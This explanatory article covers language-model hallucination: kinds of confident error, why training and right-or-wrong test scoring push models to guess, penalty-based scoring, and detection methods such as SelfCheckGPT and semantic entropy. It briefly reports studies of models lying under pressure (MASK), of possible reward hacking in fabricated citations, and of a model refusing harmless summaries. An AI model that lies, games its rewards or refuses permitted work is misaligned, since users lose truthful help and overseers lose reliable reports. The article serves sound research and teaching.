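# Confident Errors in Language Models: Detecting Hallucination and Telling Users What Is Uncertain

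## What a confident error is and what can be done about it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, roughly a word at a time. Chatbots built on these models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude said it was the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

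All three answers are wrong. PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program introduced in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). According to NIH's help page *PGGB on Biowulf*, it compares many genomes and builds one graph of where they match and where they differ. Claude's answer does not even fit the letters. ChatGPT said that the abbreviation can mean different things in different contexts, but it did not warn that its own answer might be wrong. None of the three replied "I don't know" or asked which field the question came from. Each made a confident error, which is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt.

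### From predicted words to an answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the word that actually came next. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the result with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". A model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. These probabilities describe how such sentences tend to continue, not what the Bank will do, although the two often match because much of what people write is true.

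The software draws one word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Over ten runs, "raise" would come up about six times and "hold" perhaps once. A setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary. At zero the software always picks the most likely word, and higher values make unlikely words more probable. Because each new word depends on the ones before it, an early error tends to lead to more errors. For example, once the model has written "Perfect Guard", "Group Buy" is a possible way to finish the phrase.

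A model with only this training is an autocomplete system. Kalai and colleagues note that it may complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with an invented date if that birthday never appeared in its data. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes. This post-training reduces hallucination but does not end it, partly because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

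### The kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that the supplied source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for claims that the source document did not support, and as models grew more capable, it came to include false statements about the world in general.

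Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to narrow the term "hallucination" to confident errors. They reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for the same restriction. In their view, an error with a suitable hedge, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", is a hypothesis for the user to consider. The wider definition has a practical advantage because it covers both hedged and unhedged errors, and "confident error" can name the more dangerous kind.

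Hallucinations differ in whether they change when the same question is asked again. A confabulation is an arbitrary wrong answer that tends to change. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Only the random draw differed between runs. The three PGGB answers look like confabulations, but we have only one from each chatbot, and confirming this would require asking each of them several more times.

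A systematic error is a wrong answer that the model gives every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors by drawing fifteen more answers, at moderate temperature, to every question a model got wrong. It counted an error as systematic only if all fifteen meant the same as the first. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but as many systematic errors or slightly more. Systematic errors also tend to be specific to one model. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%.

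Rephrasing a question is a different test from repeating it, and can classify errors differently. Kim and colleagues varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings for two small models, and found that 62% of the questions first answered wrongly got a right answer under at least one variation. They use "confabulation" for the errors that survive every rephrasing, which is close to the opposite of the older meaning. Because a single correct reply among many attempts was enough, some of that 62% may be luck rather than knowledge that the first wording failed to elicit.

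Other hallucinations can be detected only by comparing the output with a source document. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the right revenue but contradicts the article by stating that the company exceeded expectations. A summary can also add something the article doesn't mention, such as the chief executive's age. The addition counts as unsupported even if it is true, because the reader of a summary wants to know what the article contains.

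Some confident errors are outdated facts. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the current figure in the Bank's own data is 5.00%. If the old rate dominates the training text, the model will repeat it on every run, so an outdated fact will often look like any other systematic error. The remedy is different, though, because the system needs to look up the current figure.

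None of these is a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to accept as true. Whether a language model believes anything is open to dispute, so the paper uses the answer that the model gives consistently to neutral questions as a substitute for belief. The model first answers under pressure, for example when asked to write a press statement for which the truth is inconvenient, and then answers the neutral questions. Its statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer. Of 30 models, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (−0.60). The PGGB question was a neutral one, and nothing suggests that the chatbots held back a better answer.

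A model may have internal signs of doubt and still answer in a firm tone because its training favored firm answers. This is not a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition, because the model has not contradicted a belief. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude sets a stricter standard, which is that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The firm tone is a failure of honesty by that standard, even when the answer is right.

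### Cases that strain the definitions

When the model in the sotorasib example happens to answer G12C, the statement is true, so it is not a hallucination, and any test that compares answers with an answer key will mark it correct. Yet the model could just as easily have produced the wrong variant. A true answer can also rest on a false reason. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that correctly advises against a mortgage but cites an income-to-loan limit of 0.7 where the guidelines set 0.6. The advice is correct but the stated reason is a hallucination, which matters to anyone who has to defend the decision or apply the same rule to the next applicant.

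Questions with a false premise are harder, because every direct answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who says Freedonia is on the east coast, north of New York, and asks for its capital. Freedonia is a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film, and the document that the system retrieved includes this fact. The model should use the document to reject the premise, rather than accept the user's claim and answer "Freedstadt".

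Models often fail to challenge false claims in a user's question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) built queries from about 13,000 claims and worded each at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. They tested models from late 2025 that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest wording. Reasoning improved accuracy slightly, but it also made the models take sides more often, so the remaining errors were firmer in tone.

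In requested fiction, by contrast, the sentences are false but the model has made no error. Anthropic separates sincere assertions, which the speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. A short story, role-play or one-sided essay written on request is performative, so it is neither a lie nor a hallucination. Fiction can still contain errors when judged against its own source. Suppose a user supplies a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who works on summarization would call this a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering would not. They propose that every test specify its source of truth and which source takes precedence in a conflict. This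 still requires judgment, but it lets others see what was decided.

### Detecting an error, deciding what to do, telling the user

To handle errors, a system has to detect that an answer is doubtful, decide what to do about it, and tell the user how doubtful it is.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested whether users could spot errors just by reading the answers of the small model that Apple builds into its devices. The study collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong, and measured fifteen features that a user could notice, including length, readability, hedges and the confidence figure itself. A classifier trained on all fifteen could hardly distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. These features were little more informative for the other small models in the comparison.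 Detection therefore has to use something beyond the look of a single answer, such as repeated runs, outside sources or the model's internal signals.

The second step depends on the stakes. A system with a doubtful answer can give it with a hedge, search for better information, ask the user for context, or abstain (decline to answer). In a comparison from Kalai and colleagues, an invented meaning for an abbreviation does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. The same level of doubt might justify guessing about the abbreviation and abstaining about the elevator. The third step can fail even when the first two succeed, since users may overlook a warning or treat it as a formality.

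Each step relies on some measure of confidence, which can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that answers ten questions, marks each answer "60% sure", and gets six right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. The second is discrimination, the ability of a score to rank wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. The model's score has none, because it is the same for the six right answers and the four wrong ones.

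Suppose that a second model attaches 99% to its six right answers and 95% to its four wrong ones. Its average confidence is about 97%, but only 60% of its answers are right. That gap of about 37 points means its calibration is very poor. Its discrimination is perfect, because rejecting every answer below 97% removes all the errors and no right answers. This model is much easier to repair than one that attaches 60% to every answer. A developer who has seen enough of its answers can relabel 99% as "almost certainly right" and 95% as "probably wrong", whereas relabeling a constant 60% cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

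Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The constant 60% scores 0.5, and the classifier that Pandey and colleagues trained on the fifteen visible features scored 0.55.

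To act on a score, someone has to choose a cut-off. An imperfect detector will then make two kinds of mistake: flagging right answers as doubtful (false alarms) and letting wrong answers through (missed errors). A stricter cut-off reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, and only better discrimination between right and wrong answers reduces both. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstention, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. The false-alarm count is also slightly misleading because it includes flagged lucky guesses, which are right answers that the model didn't really know.

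One system can also be too strict on some tasks and too lax on others. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model questions with false premises, which it should have objected to or declined to answer, and it answered 69% of them confidently. Yet it refused to summarize 18% of harmless texts, such as emails and news items, and switching on Apple's more permissive setting did not change that rate.

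## Why models guess when they do not know

Three chatbots that didn't know what PGGB stands for invented an answer instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three researchers from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech explain such guesses with a three-step argument. First, pretraining, the initial training to predict the next word, produces errors even if the training text contains none. Second, the usual tests grade answers as right or wrong, so a model scores higher by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. Third, developers choose models and training methods by these scores. The researchers prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem. The claim about grading is simple arithmetic, and the one about developers is the hardest to test. Kalai and colleagues revised the argument for *Nature* in April 2026.

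### Errors from error-free text

It might seem that a model trained only on true statements would produce only true statements. But a useful model also has to produce sentences that were not in its training text, and many false sentences look just as plausible as true ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore compare generating a statement with a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid: labeling a given statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements come from genuine, error-free text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this labeling. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem connects the two tasks:

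error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements that it labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday it is 1/364. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the cut-off and their actual share of genuine text.

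Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

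The proof considers the two kinds of labeling mistake separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, the statement's probability is below the cut-off of 1/|E|. When δ is zero, the model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as genuine text does. Very little of this probability can fall on valid statements, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

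Without δ the theorem would be false, since some models never make an error. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, check the theorem against a model that always answers "I don't know". If such admissions make up 10% of genuine text, the model labels the other 90% of valid text as errors, so its misclassification rate is 45%. It also gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 90%. Subtracting δ from twice the misclassification rate leaves zero, so the theorem permits an error rate of zero.

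Pretraining tends to rule this out. If the statements above the cut-off have too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities improves the model's predictions, so training pushes δ toward zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala explains that the model is then calibrated but still can't tell fact from fiction.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about one in five new mentions will concern someone whose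 birthday isn't in the data. The model can only guess those birthdays, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% figure holds only for large amounts of data. The full bound also subtracts 2/364 for birthdays and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the minimum error rate is just under 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight, since a program that memorizes every fact in its training data and guesses the rest has an error rate only slightly above it.

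Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns how often writers admit ignorance on a type of question, not which facts are missing from its own training data.

This account fits confabulations best. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But the number of facts that appear only once in the training text does not explain invented references, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database would be. They also blame a poor fit between model and task for mistakes in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK",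 which it reads in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. The theorem does not cover systematic errors learned from misconceptions, because it assumes that the training text is free of errors.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They assume that a computable function gives the correct answer to every question, and count any mismatch between a model and this function as a hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces their central argument to diagonalization, a technique from the theory of computation. In the simplest version, one numbers all possible models and all questions, then defines the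 correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can be wrong once on an endless list of questions and still be right almost always. They conclude that the proof that hallucination is inevitable cannot explain the trouble with practical systems. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, rejects inevitability because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

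Much of this dispute is about the definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct answer, including "I don't know." Under the ordinary definition, a hallucination has to be a false statement, so OpenAI is right. But the program with the database is a poor substitute for a chatbot because it declines almost every question. The practical issue is how many right answers a model has to give up to avoid most of its errors.

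### Guessing and right-or-wrong grades

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. OpenAI gives the example of an unknown birthday, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would make about 997 errors and gain about 3 points, so it would rank above a model that abstained and made no errors.

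Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it declined more questions, not because it lacked knowledge.

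Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appear on popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which may include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. Giving models a search engine reduces the number of unknown facts but doesn't change the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

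### Pressure from developers and raters

This incentive matters only if test scores influence how developers build models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and note that Google and OpenAI publish results on several of the ten tests. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not compare a model trained for accuracy with one trained under a penalty for errors. Developers also clearly consider more than accuracy. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. In 2026 Anthropic also reported a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

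Human ratings can also encourage models to guess. Many developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this account. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses such rewards. Because that stage changes many things at once, the measurements don't show that raters' preferences caused the loss of calibration.

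*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether invented references are a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing its purpose. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. This model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

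These results are consistent with training having rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce citations on request, whether or not it knew any. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", because settling the cause would require changing the reward during training.

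### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, with a penalty of 3 more than 75%, and with a penalty of 9 more than 90%. With L = 3, for example, an answer that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average, while one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2.

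Offering partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns none, the threshold is again 75%. Neither idea is new. India's JEE entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates learn of the penalty from the instructions, whereas tests for language models have usually applied it only during scoring.

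Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the question. When the rule is unstated, a cautious model scores poorly on tests that don't penalize wrong answers, and a bold model scores poorly on tests that penalize them heavily. If the question states the rule, the same model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. They also want to add these rules to the main tests, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test when most other scores reward guessing.

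They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025 and earlier. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If so, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This is a basic form of error detection by repeated sampling. The table compares this method with answering once. The share of wrong answers is calculated as each model's accuracy minus its net score.

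| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score, stated penalty 0 | Score, stated penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the double check reduced both errors and accuracy for every model. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10 points and its error rate by 19, so the check improves its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty would be enough. All four models would still rank lower with the check on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy.

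With the rule stated, the double check improved every score. When the penalty was zero, however, the models could not abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead, a different method that unsurprisingly helped. When the penalty was 1, the check would have helped even if the question had not mentioned the penalty, since Gemini's net score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 without a stated rule. The gain therefore comes mostly from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty has the separate benefit of letting models adjust to it. GPT-5's score without the double check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question gave the rule.

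The models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Other studies found much weaker responses. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the models still answered almost everything. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. This raised all ten models' scores at high penalties, but every score stayed below zero, partly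 because the stated confidence was too high.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning abstention. In its main test, on twelve versions of small open models, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so abstention depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold.

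Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. These models are small, which may explain some of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' results. Even so, a model that often abstains is not necessarily following the threshold.

Telling a model how its answers will be scored seems to work better when the prompt also includes other instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70% confident. They also asked for a confidence figure and listed principles in the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They tested the prompt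 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When told only to say "I don't know" if unsure, it answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong. But it gave only 47% of the right answers it was capable of, which Zong and colleagues measured by asking it to guess whenever it had abstained. With their full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, 36% of those answers were wrong, and it gave 81% of the right answers it was capable of. The simple instruction made a small Llama model decline nearly every question.

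In Zong and colleagues' comparisons, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of any part of the prompt. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, but Moon suggests that both can hold if models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward and respond little to its size. If so, an open rubric can still show whether a model adjusts to the stakes, even though stating a threshold does not reliably make it do so.

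### Users who state no penalty

Real users rarely say how bad an error would be, a limitation of open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues accept. A developer can write a threshold into the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation, which may suit a product with one purpose. A general chatbot has to judge the stakes of each question itself, and an open rubric doesn't test that skill because it states the penalty for a wrong answer. A test with hidden penalties that vary by context could measure it, but its designers would first have to agree on how harmful each error is. The scoring also doesn't account for replies such as "I would guess", which may be more useful than a firm answer or a refusal.

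Wei Xing objected in 2025 that users may leave a system that often declines to answer. The concern is reasonable, because on SimpleQA Gemini declined about 30% of the questions with the double check, compared with about 1% without it. Many of these questions are obscure, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower. But if users do prefer a chatbot that always answers, they reward guessing just as an accuracy leaderboard does, and changing the tests will not remove that incentive. Developers can reduce the number of right answers users lose by making the model decline more selectively. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its potential right answers under the simple instruction, but only about a fifth under Zong and colleagues' prompt.

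## Detecting errors by asking the model several times

In the SimpleQA experiment, the double check accepted an answer only if the model gave it twice. The premise is that a model will repeat an answer it has learned and vary one it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. Lionel Messi is so famous that a model will complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" almost every time. For "John Smith is a", it will spread its probability over many professions, so repeated runs will produce different ones. Someone who sees only a chatbot's text, not its probabilities, can still detect this spread by asking again.

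### Comparing a passage with other versions of itself

Manakul and colleagues tested the premise on GPT-3. They had it write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labeled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 27% were fully accurate. They also had GPT-3 write 20 more passages from each prompt at a temperature of 1, and compared every original sentence with all 20.

SelfCheckGPT has five versions, which make this comparison in different ways. In the most accurate one, a language model judges whether each new passage supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the share of passages that do not. If 15 of the 20 passages don't support it, the sentence scores 0.75. The simplest version only counts words, and gives a sentence a high score if one of its words is rare in the new passages, as an invented birthplace probably would be.

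With the most accurate version, a passage's average score correlated with the human labels at 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Using four new passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.76. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the new passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86, so the model's other answers were a good but imperfect substitute for a source. The test was fairly easy, because GPT-3 invented so much that some passages had nothing to do with the real person.

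The method can count an omission as a disagreement. If a true detail about someone's schooling appears in only 5 of 20 biographies, the sentence scores 0.75, as an invented detail might. Another version measures contradictions instead of missing support, since a biography that leaves out the school does not contradict one that names it. This version did slightly worse in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.74.

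### Semantic entropy, step by step

A month before SelfCheckGPT appeared, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed a way to reduce a set of answers to a single number. The method starts from entropy, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread over possible outcomes. Entropy overstates a model's uncertainty when applied directly to text, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes.

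Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these wordings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Semantic entropy first adds the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. This gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in their 2024 paper. Their system draws ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes this judgment with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own says nothing about France. The software compares each answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It then computes

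semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups. If the developer can't see the model's probabilities, p can simply be the group's share of the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose that, of ten answers about the target of sotorasib, seven name KRAS G12C, two name KRAS G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The group of seven contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7, or 0.25, to the entropy. The pair contributes 0.32 and the single answer 0.23, so the total is 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The table compares this split with others.

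| Size of each group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a split of 7, 2 and 1, although its leading answer has less support. Entropy measures how scattered the answers are, and scatter is only a rough guide to whether the leading answer is right. Entropy is also a score for the question as a whole, so it would be 0.80 whether the chatbot had shown the user KRAS G12C or the unrelated protein.

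Ten answers may also be too few to reveal an alternative. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that all ten runs will give the same answer.

In one example where the method worked as intended, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 what STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids, does. The model's main answer was that the protein inhibits a pathway called mTOR. Its answers in further runs were that it regulates cell movement, gene recombination, or fat breakdown in the liver. Every answer was fluent and specific, and only the disagreement between them indicated a possible error.

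Kuhn and colleagues found the same pattern on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, using an open model with 30 billion parameters. Ten answers contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests of six models on five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. They consider 0.79 a lower bound on its ability to detect confabulations, because the wrong answers in the tests also included systematic errors.

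### Answers that differ without being wrong

A model's answers can vary because a question has several correct answers, not because the model is guessing. If a user asks for the name of a French city, ten runs might produce ten different correct answers, which would give a semantic entropy of 2.30. A question about an abbreviation such as PGGB can raise the same problem, because many abbreviations have several real meanings.

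Right answers can also differ in detail. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital television service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Farquhar and colleagues' software put these answers in separate groups because the year does not entail the day, so it wrongly flagged the question. The difference wouldn't matter to most users, but it might to someone checking a contract.

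Borderline cases like this can make the score depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the grouping model classifies "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but doesn't classify those two as equivalent. If "October 1998" comes first, the other two join its group and the entropy is zero. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" starts a second group and the entropy is above zero. Li and Du (2026) avoid this in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* by allowing an answer to belong partly to several groups. They designed their method for short answers.

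Longer answers need a different procedure, because two biographies of the same person will rarely mean exactly the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, since the model might write about the person's family in one run and career in the next. Farquhar and colleagues break a biography into separate claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. For the claim that someone was born in 1931, the question might be "When was she born?" The original model answers each question three times, and the system computes the semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim together. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions.

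They tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Across 150 claims, the method separated true from false better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small, but the method shows which claims are doubtful, which a single score for the whole biography would not.

### Errors that repeat

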